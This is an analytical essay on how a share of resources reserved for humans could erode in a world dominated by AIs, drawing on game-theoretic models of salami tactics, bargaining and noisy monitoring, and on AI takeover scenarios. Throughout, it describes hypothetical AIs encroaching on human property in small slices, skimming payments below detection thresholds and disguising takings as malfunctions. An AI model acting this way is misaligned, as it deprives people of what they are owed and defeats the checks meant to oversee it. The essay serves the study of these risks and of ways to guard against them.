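# How a protected human share could erode in a world of powerful AIs: small takings, reinterpretation and competitive selection

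## The human share and the ways it could be lost

A human share is a portion of resources, territory or income that an agreement or legal order reserves for humans in a world where artificial intelligences (AIs) hold most of the power. Discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every task, sometimes raise the idea. Humans could not defend their share by force, so it would last only as long as some stronger party upheld the arrangement. The share could shrink slowly, without anyone calling any one step a theft, though much of the debate concerns whether AIs would kill or rob humans outright.

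### Why anyone proposes a share

Discussions of the human share usually start from the expectation that AIs will end up with nearly everything. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives an economic reason to expect extreme concentration of some kind. Until now machines have needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which has limited how concentrated wealth can become. If robots and software can do every job, that limit disappears. Income from work shrinks to a negligible share of the total, and whoever saves the most and invests for the longest term comes to own almost everything.

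Trammell has rich humans in mind, but if AIs can own property, they could plausibly be the highest savers. The blogger Guive Assadi, interviewed in episode 48 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, expects AIs to "control most of the property" largely regardless of what humans decide, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. Humans would live off land and company shares.

Moral arguments could also lead to humans holding only a small share. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers artificial minds whose claims to resources might be stronger than any human's. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, the paper discusses a compromise that gives the vast majority of resources to the digital minds and leaves some for humans. Both sides might accept this because a world full of digital minds would produce far more than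 a world without them.

A small share is worth discussing because humans need so little. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius, 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Dividing the first area by the second gives the fraction Earth receives, R²/4d².

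Even this is far more than people use. The Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. A human body runs on some 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The practical requirement is a good deal higher because growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but Earth still receives much more than people need.

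### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that the small size of Earth's share is no reason to expect a superintelligence to leave it alone. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky attributes to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 just because he can afford it. Whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because at $77 each Arnault would run out of money before he had funded three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that.

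Yudkowsky also argues that humans could not buy the sunlight. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their labor was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

This seems right about an AI that is wholly indifferent to humans. But Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals that people intend), had already replied in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that very slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide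 what the AI did. People spend that share of their resources on things they barely care about; a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay added that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, and that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have.

Soares was not persuaded. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes much more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also expects that an AI with some fondness for "something kinda like humans" might build an improved version and not keep the originals, much as people trying to preserve nature might rearrange it to suit their taste.

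In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs that seized power against their developers' intentions would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He puts the chance of that motivation failing anyway at 20 percent, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that it exists and keeps humans alive. It might fail because the AIs are impatient, because they are racing one another, or because they never attend to such a low priority. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of the AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 or 15 percent. These guesses are so far apart that neither deserves much weight.

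Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in a shelter while industry boils the oceans would take less than that, and keeping them only as software copies of their brains might take a trillionth. So an AI that cares just enough to keep humans alive could cut the resources it uses for them by a factor of a thousand by moving them from an intact Earth into software. Slight concern for humans might keep humanity going indefinitely and still do little to protect the share they originally held.

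### A sample settlement, and four forms of share

An imaginary agreement makes the possibilities easier to compare. In it, humans keep Earth and the sunlight that falls on it, and each AI pays them a fixed fraction of its income, say one millionth. Tribute is whatever an AI gives up so that humans keep their share. This includes both the payments and any sunlight the AI could have intercepted but lets reach Earth.

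The settlement mixes several forms of share, which have different weaknesses. A territory, such as Earth, has a clear border, but activity outside it can still spoil the territory, for instance by shading or heating it. A fixed quantity, such as 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of power, would be delivered wherever humans are. An AI could still deliver all of that power after dismantling Earth, so a territory protects things that a quantity does not.

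A share set as a fraction of the total, such as one millionth of all income, grows with the economy, but humans can't check that they have received it in full unless they know the total. An income stream is a recurring payment, such as a fixed sum or a dividend on shares. People who live on one depend on the payer every year and on what the money will buy.

If the AI economy grows a thousandfold, a human share consisting of Earth or a fixed quantity of power stays the same size, so its proportion of the whole falls to a thousandth of what it was. A fractional share grows a thousandfold. An income stream could stay fixed or grow with the economy, depending on how the agreement sets the payment.

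### What counts as encroachment

Encroachment is the reduction of the human share through steps that the parties don't treat as open breaches. An open breach is a taking, whatever its size, that everyone concerned recognizes as a violation of the agreement. An AI that seizes Australia in an afternoon commits an open breach. An AI that moves its collectors one kilometre further into Earth's light each year, while the other AIs log every move as maintenance, is encroaching, even if it ends up taking more. One way to encroach is through salami tactics, where each taking is too small to provoke resistance. A war in which humans lost a tenth of their property, a possibility that the host Daniel Filan raises with Assadi on AXRP, would be an open breach even though humans kept most of their share.

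Humans can also lose share through voluntary sale or dilution, which are distinct from encroachment. In a voluntary sale, humans are free to keep their share but trade part of it for something they prefer. In dilution, humans keep everything the agreement reserved for them while the total grows. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of all wealth, and human wealth grows at 5 percent a year while AI wealth grows at 10 percent. After a century, humans are about 130 times richer but own just under 1 percent of the total, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

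Whether a decline in the human share counts as dilution depends on what the agreement promises. If it promises humans Earth, growth elsewhere dilutes their share without breaking the agreement. If it promises them a millionth of all income and payments don't keep up with growth, the AIs are underpaying.

Some cases fall between these categories. Assadi describes Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native Americans as a "semi-coerced sale". The government would offer a tribe plows and training in modern farming in exchange for most of its land, on the theory that a tribe farming that way needed perhaps a tenth of it. The government would then recognize a border around what remained. Assadi thinks the tribes might even have ended up better off. But they could not refuse the offer and keep the land, so the sale was not voluntary. Such a deal is encroachment if the only powers able to object record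 it as an ordinary purchase. Encroachment can therefore sometimes leave its victims richer, so a rising standard of living is poor evidence that a share is safe.

Persuasion is harder to classify. *on owning galaxies*, an essay sceptical that human property would survive superintelligence, raises the possibility that an AI could get people to sign everything away in a legally binding form without threatening anyone. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay illustrated the difficulty by asking how anyone would confirm that a dog had made a fair trade if dogs could own things. A reasonable rule is to count a deal as encroachment when the humans could not have understood what they were giving up, but other AIs may be the only ones able to judge the deal.

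Rising prices are a third case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until humans can't afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. If the agreement promised a fixed sum of money each year, humans could receive every payment in full and still starve. This is dilution as defined above, provided nobody has tampered with the terms. Whether dilution is harmless, as in the century of growth example, or fatal depends largely on the form of the share.

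### Losing a share and losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues worry much less about price rises than about people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems cannot run without human labor and cooperation. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that income. A government that lives off taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, but it would have much less reason if it lived off taxes on AI profits, as oil states already illustrate.

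Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay wealthy or perhaps grow wealthier but lose their say in how the world develops, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is compatible with an intact human share. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar outcome, in which superintelligent AIs use few resources to secure humanity's survival and as much flourishing as its allotted resources allow, but humans don't control the future at large. People living under the sample settlement would be in roughly that position from the first day, because they would have given up the rest of the solar system and kept a guaranteed share.

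The two losses are still connected, because influence helps protect a guarantee. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state hands out AI-generated wealth to people who no longer earn any, it gains leverage over them. A human share paid through AI-run institutions would give those institutions the same leverage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out political conflict and organized resistance, which have redirected many earlier technologies. The objection is strong for the years in which humans still hold power and could bargain over what a share contains, but weaker afterwards, because the reason for guaranteeing a share is that humans would by then have lost the means to resist.

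### Who upholds the share

Humans cannot enforce the agreement themselves, so it needs a guarantor powerful enough to do so, which here means one or more AIs. *on owning galaxies* observes that property has always rested on somebody's capacity for violence, whether the owner's or a state's.

If one AI or one unified group is so dominant that no rival can seriously oppose it, it both owes the tribute and guarantees it. It decides what the agreement means and whether it has kept its side. Whether humans keep their share then depends on that AI's goals and whether those goals stay the same.

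In a multipolar world, several AIs or groups of AIs hold comparable power and none controls the rest. The guarantors of the human share are then the same parties that owe tribute. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, hopes for this arrangement because he thinks AIs would leave human property alone for fear of making their own less secure, which can be called the precedent argument. They might police one another, as he says the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. But each would save a little if they all agreed to overlook a shortfall, and competition may favor whichever of them pays the least.

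## Takings too small to be worth resisting

The economist Thomas Schelling gives the standard account of salami tactics in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his example, a child whose parents have told it to stay out of the water sits on the bank with its feet in. When nobody objects, it stands up, and no more of it is wet than before. Next it wades about at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, arguing that it keeps going back and forth, so the depth averages out. Before long the parents are shouting at it not to swim out of sight.

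Schelling argued that states can do the same to one another because the limits of their commitments are vague. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. So every government will tolerate some trespassing, and usually nobody knows exactly how much. A rival can find out by probing in ways it can disown. It stops a convoy or sends a plane across the border, and if it meets resistance, it calls the incident a mistake. If it meets none, it does the same again until it has set a precedent. As long as nothing clearly separates a small trespass from a large one, the rival never has to commit the single dramatic act that the other side has promised to respond to.

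An AI could probe the sample settlement by letting one of its collectors drift into Earth's light and blaming a faulty thruster. If the other AIs accept that explanation, it could use the same one for a second collector.

Pressure can also build without any trespass. Schelling observed that landlords seldom drag tenants out of the building, because turning off the water and electricity and waiting works just as well, and no single day of waiting provokes a fight. Tribute that arrived a week late one year and a month late the next would put the same kind of pressure on people who live off it.

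### The arithmetic of slices

Suppose a share is worth 100 to its defender, a taker removes slices worth 4 each, and the defender would lose 5 by resisting any one of them. The defender then does better to let the first slice go. The same is true of every later slice, so after 25 slices nothing remains.

Each of the defender's decisions was right when considered on its own. It would have spent 125 resisting all 25 slices, more than the whole share was worth. If resisting protects only the slice in question, the defender is right to give way every time, and the only problem is that defending the share takes more than it is worth.

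If one act of resistance instead stops the current slice and all later ones, resisting the first slice costs 5 and saves 100. Resistance is still worthwhile at the 24th slice, where it saves 8. Only the last slice, worth 4, isn't worth resisting. A defender in this position should resist immediately.

One act of resistance would presumably stop the rest of the takings by convincing the taker that the defender will resist again, but a taker that knows what the defender would lose by resisting has no reason to believe this. It can reason backwards from the 25th and last slice, where the defender has only 4 at stake and gives way. Nothing that happens at the 24th slice can change this, so the defender has only 4 at stake there too and gives way again. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first slice. The defender would gain enormously by binding itself in advance to resist every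 taking, since the taker would then never start and the defender would never have to resist. But once a slice is gone, the defender does better by breaking that promise.

This argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the taker knows how much the defender would lose by resisting. If the taker thinks that loss might be 3, or that the defender might resist on principle, then an early fight could change its mind, so the defender has a reason to resist early. Second, the argument starts from the last slice and works backward, but a share that renews each year, like tribute, has no last slice. Both sides could then come to expect that giving way once will lead to all the later takings, which would make the first one worth resisting. But they could equally well come to expect that the defender will always give way.

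### When each loss weakens the defender

Real losses often make the loser weaker, whereas the arithmetic above assumes the defender is as strong at the 25th slice as at the first. The political scientist James Fearon worked out the consequences of such weakening in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996).

Two states divide a territory, with state 1 holding a fraction x and state 2 holding the rest. In each period state 1 imposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War eliminates one state and gives the other the whole territory from then on. State 1 wins with probability p(x), where x is the division in the previous period, because state 1 needs time to turn new land into military strength. War costs the two states c₁ and c₂, in units where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1. Both states discount anything one period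 away by a factor δ between 0 and 1, and a δ close to 1 means they are very patient. Each state knows everything about the other, so war cannot result from miscalculation.

If state 2 fights, it can expect (1 − p(x_old))/(1 − δ) − c₂. If it accepts, it enjoys what remains of its territory for one period, which it values at u₂(1 − x_new), and it can still fight next period at somewhat worse odds. So it gives way whenever

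(1 − p(x_old))/(1 − δ) − c₂ ≤ u₂(1 − x_new) + δ[(1 − p(x_new))/(1 − δ) − c₂].

State 1 does best to demand exactly enough to make the two sides equal, and then to do the same next period. Fearon proved that the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither state can gain by abandoning), and that the states never fight in it. The proof assumes that neither state likes gambling for its own sake, that they can divide the territory as finely as they please, and that p(x) has no sudden jumps.

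In the simplest case, p(x) = x, so a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and state 2 values land in proportion to its area. Each slice is then c₂(1 − δ)². If war would harm state 2 as much as losing one period's use of the entire territory, c₂ = 1. With δ = 0.9, state 1 then takes 1 percent of the territory each period, and if state 2 began with half, it disappears after 50 periods. With δ = 0.99, the slice falls to 0.01 percent and the process takes 5,000 periods, so greater patience delays state 2's disappearance but doesn't prevent it. Once p(x) reaches 1 − c₂(1 − δ)², state 2 hands over everything it has left, because the remnant is too small to be worth a war it would almost certainly lose.

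State 1 keeps taking slices because gaining land makes it more powerful. If territory didn't affect the odds of winning a war, state 1 would take c₂(1 − δ), which is 10 percent in the first example, and then stop. State 2 would lose more at the start than it does under slicing, but it would keep the rest.

The outcome also depends on how strongly a state's odds of winning a war respond to its share of the land. Fearon assumes the odds rise in a straight line with slope b and are even when the states hold equal land. If b is below 1, so that extra land adds relatively little military strength, the slicing slows and approaches a stable division at x = ½ + c₂(1 − δ)/(1 − b). With b at one half and the earlier numbers, state 2 keeps 30 percent. If b is above 1, a small initial advantage grows until one state has eliminated the other, or nearly so.

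State 2 fights if p(x) jumps. Imagine that the present division, x̂, runs along a mountain pass, and that any further concession would put state 1 on the other side of it. Suppose also that state 1 would rather go to war than live with x̂ forever, which means p(x̂) > u₁(x̂) + c₁(1 − δ). State 2 now has to concede something or fight, and it chooses to fight if

1 − p(x̂) − c₂(1 − δ) > (1 − δ)u₂(1 − x̂) + δ[1 − p⁺(x̂) − c₂(1 − δ)],

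where p⁺(x̂) is state 1's chance of winning just beyond the pass. This always holds if the states are patient enough. Both would prefer a deal in which state 1 crossed the pass and then restrained its demands, but state 1 can't make anyone believe that it would. Land that comes only in indivisible lumps can lead to war for much the same reason.

The no-war result is therefore somewhat fragile, though perhaps less so than it looks. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in state 1's chance of winning can start a war, because the war's losses occur only once and a one-time loss matters little to a very patient state. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over. The jump must then be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, for example, the jump must be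 at least 25 percentage points. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) cites work by Thomas Chadefaux showing that bargaining over the sources of power can also end in war when the two sides value the future differently.

Humans under the sample settlement would lose their share faster than state 2 does. State 2 survives for a while because it could fight and might win. If humans have no chance of winning, then p = 1, and the condition for surrendering everything in one step holds from the first period. Gradual erosion happens to a party with some strength, so if the human share shrinks gradually, that will probably be because someone stronger is defending it.

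Suppose a guarantor takes the place of state 2 and the territory is all the sunlight in the solar system, with Earth's portion on the guarantor's side. With c₂ at 1 and δ at 0.99, the guarantor gives up a hundredth of a percent of the sunlight each period without fighting. Earth's entire portion is about 1/220,000 of that amount, so in the model the guarantor wouldn't fight over losing all of it. The model leaves out the guarantor's reputation and any response milder than war, so this isn't a forecast. It does suggest that a taking too small to resist could include everything humans own.

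### Five conditions that favor slicing

Richard Maass, also a political scientist, asked when a state will choose salami tactics in the first place. His model covers some of what Fearon's leaves out. The taker carries out a *fait accompli*, a limited gain made without permission in the hope that the other side will accept it. The other side may respond with war, but also with sanctions or some other penalty, and it isn't sure what the taker will want next. It gives way when

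r > v(i + x_R),

where r is the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation undoes the taking, i the size of the loss, and x_R the further losses that it fears will follow.

With the earlier numbers, r is 5 and i is 4. If retaliation is certain to work, the defender will resist if it expects to lose just 1 more unit later. If retaliation has less than a 5 percent chance of working, the defender gives way even when it expects to lose the entire 100. So a taker can avoid a fight by persuading the defender that this slice is the last, or by making the slice impossible to take back.

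Maass used this model to derive five conditions under which salami tactics are most attractive, and illustrated them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain in the 1810s and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine from 2008. The sample settlement meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The tactic is most attractive when retaliation would do serious harm to the retaliator. Spain could not risk war over Florida because it would have lost the rest of its empire. In a war between AIs, the guarantor would probably lose far more than Earth is worth to it. AIs that trade with one another could respond with less harm to themselves, for example by withholding payments from the offender. But such responses can hurt the offender without recovering what it took. Russia kept Crimea even though its prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost the country more than $100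 billion by the end of 2015.

Slicing is also more attractive when the taking is hard to reverse, which varies across the parts of the settlement. An AI can move a collector back out of Earth's light or pay overdue tribute with interest, but nobody can restore an extinct species or, realistically, a mountain range.

The settlement most fully meets the condition that taking be easy for the taker. President Madison began the annexation of West Florida by sending one agent to encourage a local rebellion. An AI would have to do even less. It could underpay tribute by doing nothing. An AI already building collectors around the Sun might find it easier to shade Earth than to position them to avoid doing so, and no one on Earth could stop it.

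A taker also benefits from calming its rival's fear of what it will do next. Madison blamed private adventurers for raids that his own government had encouraged, and President Putin suggested that the unmarked soldiers in Crimea had bought their uniforms in local shops. An AI might present its collectors as a shield against asteroids. The guarantor might need little reassurance, because the human share is so small that the guarantor could lose all of it and barely notice. The guarantor would have more reason to worry if it suspected that the same AI would take the guarantor's own resources afterwards.

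The last condition is that the taker expects one gain to lead to others. When the United States acquired Florida in 1819, it renounced its claim to Texas, but six years later it instructed its envoy to ask Mexico about moving the border. This condition applies poorly to the settlement, because taking Earth would not lead to comparable gains, and the gain from its sunlight is so small that a modest penalty or a slight preference for keeping one's word would outweigh it. The gain would matter more to AIs in very close competition, or to an AI that saw taking Earth as practice for taking from weaker AIs.

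The human share's one real protection is that almost nobody has much reason to want it, but almost nobody has much reason to defend it either.

### A guarantor with little at stake

Each slice in the earlier example is worth 4 to humans, who can't resist. Suppose it is worth only 0.1 to the guarantor, who can resist but loses 5 by doing so. The whole share is then worth 2.5 to the guarantor. The earlier defender had good reason to fight if one act of resistance would stop all later slices, but this guarantor doesn't, because even permanent safety for the whole share is worth less to it than what it would lose in a single fight. Giving the guarantor a way to commit itself to resisting would not help much either, since it has no wish to do so.

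Military alliances have a milder version of the same problem. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The lecture notes *credible commitments* describe how West Berlin might have fallen during the Cold War. After a few border clashes, a Soviet division comes in to keep order. It closes the road to the city, and East Germany then offers to feed the population. None of these steps is clearly an invasion. An American threat had to cover such steps, and the Americans had to want to carry it out.

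Schelling's solution was to connect the protected place to something the guarantor cares about for its own sake. If the United States let the Soviet Union have California, it could never convince anyone that it would fight for Oregon. Defending Berlin likewise protected the credibility of its promises everywhere else. A guarantor AI could have the same kind of reason to defend a trivial slice of Earth, but the precedent argument depends on whether AIs would see human property as tied to the credibility of their other promises.

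Even if they would, humans would still be relying on a party that cares mainly about whether somebody obeys a rule. Schelling compared this kind of guarantor to a disciplinarian, for whom any benefit to the victim may be incidental, and noted that the victim might prefer not to be fought over. Humans could easily share that preference if the fight took place near Earth. The guarantor might also accept a settlement that upholds the rule but leaves humans no better off, such as fining the offending AI, keeping the fine, and letting the collectors stay where they are.

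Weak allies have sometimes raised their protector's stake in defending them. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist-held mainland, from which they could not easily escape. The United States had no great desire to fight for Quemoy, but it now had to help or watch its ally suffer a military disaster. Humans might try something similar by inviting the guarantor to keep valuable equipment on Earth, so that an attack on their share would also damage its property. This would work only while Earth was a sensible place to keep such equipment, and it would give the guarantor its own claim to part of the planet.

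When several AIs share the guarantee, each may wait for another to act, and they may also doubt each other's commitment. Robert Farley points out in *Slice that Salami!* that salami slicing works best against coalitions whose members have such doubts. The slicer can also exploit differences in how much the members value a particular object. If one AI cares about Earth's wildlife and another cares only about receiving tribute on time, a careful taker would offend only one of them at a time.

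### Lines, penalties and commitments

A bright line is a rule so clear that everyone can see whether someone has broken it. It protects a share by making small slices impossible. In Fearon's example, state 2 would give up a slice of 1 percent without fighting but would fight over 2 percent. If the border could move only in steps of 2 percent, state 1 would have to choose between the existing border and a war. In that example it prefers the existing border, so the border would stay where it is. This is a good reason to promise humans a whole planet rather than whatever portion of one seems reasonable at the time.

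West Berlin was a small, precisely defined area full of Western soldiers, who could not have ignored even a minor incursion. They numbered only about 12,000 and could not have defeated the Red Army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for their governments to stay out. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was much vaguer, and when the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments interpreted that commitment as not requiring them to knock it down.

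The weakness is that takers look for places where the line is blurred. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted such gray areas. The sample settlement defines Earth's surface reasonably well but not its sunlight. A rule against casting any shadow on Earth would outlaw ordinary spacecraft, so the agreement has to allow some shading, and we should expect AIs to use all of what it allows.

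A line also loses force if someone crosses it and nothing happens. Western countries supplied Ukraine with tanks, F-16 aircraft and longer-range missiles despite apparent Russian red lines. According to an analysis from the think tank Defense Priorities, some commentators and Ukraine's President Zelensky concluded that the West could do practically anything without risking escalation. They may have been wrong. After enough unanswered crossings, nobody can tell which lines are real, and the next crossing may start a war.

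Property rights are sometimes defended as a line of this kind. On this view, people can resist a growing state only if they agree on where to make a stand, and "this is mine" is an unusually easy line to agree on. A new recurring tax on things people already own may be small and economically efficient, but it makes ownership mean less, and so makes it harder to rally people against the next demand. Defenders of this view explicitly reject the slice-by-slice calculation. They note that courts punish thieves even when the trial costs more than the thief took, because property would otherwise be insecure.

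This is a good answer to the claim that each slice is too small to matter, but it relies on a public that can resist once it has agreed where to draw the line. Under the sample settlement, humans could agree and still be unable to resist, so the line would hold only if the AIs treated human ownership as the same thing as their own.

Automatic penalties are meant to take away a decision that the defender keeps getting wrong. If every slice of 4 brings a penalty of 6, the taker loses 2 each time and has no reason to begin. But the penalty has to apply every time. In Maass's model, a taker goes ahead despite certain retaliation when (1 − v)(i + x_S) > c + u, where c is the cost of the taking, u the punishment, and x_S the further gains the taker expects. A taker that is penalized 6 for the first slice and then takes the remaining 96 without penalty gains 94 overall.

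The penalty need not fall every time if it is large enough. Schelling suggested that occasional booby traps, placed at random, might serve in place of a reliable trip-wire. Suppose the guarantor punishes one slice in twenty, chosen at random, with a penalty of 100. The taker then gains 4 from each slice but loses 5 on average, and it has only a 28 percent chance of taking all 25 slices unpunished. The guarantor avoids most of the fights. But when a trap goes off, the guarantor still loses 5 over a slice worth 0.1 to it, so it will be tempted to claim a malfunction and withhold the penalty. If it can't stop the penalty, a genuine accident could set off a disaster. This trade-off gets worse as the penalty gets larger.

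That leaves commitments that the guarantor cannot bargain away. Schelling gives two examples. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize if the country came under attack, whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of 1940 told soldiers to regard any instruction to surrender as enemy propaganda. Both were apparently meant for discipline and morale, but Schelling thought they might also help deter an attacker by making resistance more credible.

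An AI might be able to bind itself more firmly than any army could, if it could build successors that were incapable of trading away the human share. But it might also be able to undo whatever it had built, and other AIs would have to judge whether it could. Firm commitments also have a drawback for humans. If the guarantor can't agree to any reduction in the share, humans can't sell part of it, even for something they would much rather have. Allowing sales by consent would solve that but create a new gray area, since a taker could present each slice as a purchase. Neither commitments nor penalties help when the guarantor fails to notice that a slice has been taken.

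## Takings too small or obscure to be detected

A guarantor facing salami tactics sees each small taking but decides it isn't worth fighting over. Even if the guarantor would respond to any loss, humans could lose their share to an AI whose takings the guarantor never noticed, or noticed but couldn't prove to anyone else.

### Skimming within the margin of error

Suppose the guarantor measures the human share once a year with an error of 1 percent, and an AI skims off 0.2 percent of what remains each year. The guarantor compares each measurement with the one before, but measurement error produces random differences several times larger than the 0.2 percent drop, so the comparison never reveals the skimming. After a century, the AI has taken about 18 percent of the original share (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

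A comparison with a fixed starting point would show a loss of 2 percent after ten years, twice the measurement error of 1 percent. If that error is a standard deviation, chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about 2 percent of the time, so a cautious guarantor might wait a little longer. A trend line through fifteen yearly measurements would show a decline more than three times its standard error.

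The guarantor missed the skimming because it judged each year's change separately. It already had the evidence in its measurements, since the yearly changes add up to the total change since the first measurement.

The choice of baseline also determines how much a careful AI can take. If the guarantor compares the human share only with the previous year's, the AI can take 0.2 percent a year forever, but if the guarantor compares it with the original share, the AI has to stop at around 2 percent in total. Better instruments would reduce both figures, but they wouldn't stop losses from accumulating under the one-year baseline.

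Fisheries scientists call this problem a shifting baseline. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so a very large decline looked modest to each. If the human share shrank by 0.2 percent a year, it would lose about 6 percent in thirty years, and people born then might regard the remainder as the whole. AIs could keep perfect records for far longer, but a guarantor that recalibrated its instruments every year to current conditions would still shift the baseline, and averaging its measurements would not correct the drift.

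In the sample settlement, it would be hard to take sunlight secretly for long. A planet's temperature varies roughly with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs, so losing 18 percent would cool Earth by more than ten degrees Celsius, which people would notice without instruments. Losing 2 percent would cool it by more than a degree, though people might argue for decades about the cause.

Payments are easier to skim. If AI income grows by 10 percent a year and the skimmed payment grows by 9.78 percent, humans still receive more money every year, and comparing the latest payment with the first shows a large gain. The payment should instead be compared with the promised fraction of the AIs' total income, but the AIs may be the only ones who know that total.

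### How noise causes fights

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2023) models what happens when one party can see only roughly what another has taken. A claimant takes an amount x of a pie worth 1, and a responder either accepts, which leaves the claimant with x and the responder with 1 − x, or fights, which leaves both with nothing. The claimant can take more than the pie, in which case the responder would have done better to fight. So the pie corresponds to the amount an AI could take before the guarantor would prefer a fight, which may be more or less than the human share.

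The responder sees only a reading s, such as x plus a random error, where x is the amount the claimant took. A higher reading suggests that the claimant took more, but any amount taken could produce any reading.

With perfect observation, the claimant would take the entire pie and the responder would accept, since fighting gains nothing. With noise, the responder can't always accept, because the claimant would then take more than the pie. In the equilibrium with the fewest fights, the responder accepts readings up to a cutoff s* and fights above it. The claimant chooses x to maximize x·F(s*|x), where F(s*|x) is the probability that the reading falls at or below the cutoff. Taking exactly the whole pie has to be the claimant's best choice, which requires

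F(s*|1) + Fₓ(s*|1) = 0,

where Fₓ is the rate at which that probability changes as the claim grows.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the pie, this equation gives a 70 percent chance of agreement. (Wolitzky's 2022 draft gives that figure for a variance of one half, but the equation produces it when the standard deviation is one half.) The chance falls to 38 percent when the standard deviation is as large as the pie. When the standard deviation is 1 percent of the pie, the responder fights about once in 300 times.

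These fights happen even though the responder can work out exactly what the claimant took. Both would be better off if the claimant took a penny less and could prove it. Announcing a smaller claim without proof doesn't help, because every claimant would send whichever message made acceptance most likely.

In a single encounter, the claimant takes the whole pie however noisy the guarantor's readings are. More noise only makes fights more likely, and the claimant loses everything in a fight. So an AI that expected to take from humans just once would want the guarantor to have good instruments.

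Wolitzky also considers a claimant that can make a visible payment. If that payment can be as large as the most the claimant could take beyond the pie, there is an equilibrium in which the responder accepts after every reading. This suggests asking each AI to put up a visible deposit equal to the most it could secretly take. Most AIs could easily afford the deposit because the human share is so small compared with their wealth, but another AI would have to hold it.

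### Evidence that only one side can see

Skimming happens year after year, and in a repeated game the responder can do much better if the claimant also sees the readings. Wolitzky shows that sufficiently patient players can then sustain almost any division of the pie, as long as extremely high readings are nearly conclusive evidence of a large claim. The claimant takes only the agreed amount, and the responder fights whenever a reading exceeds the cutoff. Each fight risks permanent conflict, but permanent conflict is certain if the responder lets a reading above the cutoff pass.

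That last threat makes the responder fight after a bad reading. If the claimant has left it something, the responder would rather accept that than fight, but it fights because both sides would know if it backed down.

This kind of deterrence fails if only the responder sees the readings. If the claimant takes less than the whole pie, the responder does better by accepting whatever the reading, because the claimant can't tell when the responder has overlooked a bad one. But a claimant facing a responder who always accepts has no reason to take less than the whole pie, so the responder ends up with nothing. Patience can make fights rare, but it can't restore any of the responder's share.

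So a rough reading that both sides can see may protect a share when a much more accurate private one would not. Wolitzky concludes that anyone trying to deter aggressive claims can benefit from committing to publish what they know, and notes that firms and governments often conceal that they have been hacked. Under the sample settlement, AIs could publish every payment and let one another inspect the light meters on Earth.

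The proof covers only strategies in which the claimant responds to what both sides have seen, and the responder responds to that plus the latest reading. Wolitzky leaves open whether more complicated strategies could protect the responder, though he suspects they would be unrealistic. The model also has only two players. A guarantor among several AIs would also have to persuade the others, who might see its private reading as an invented excuse for an attack.

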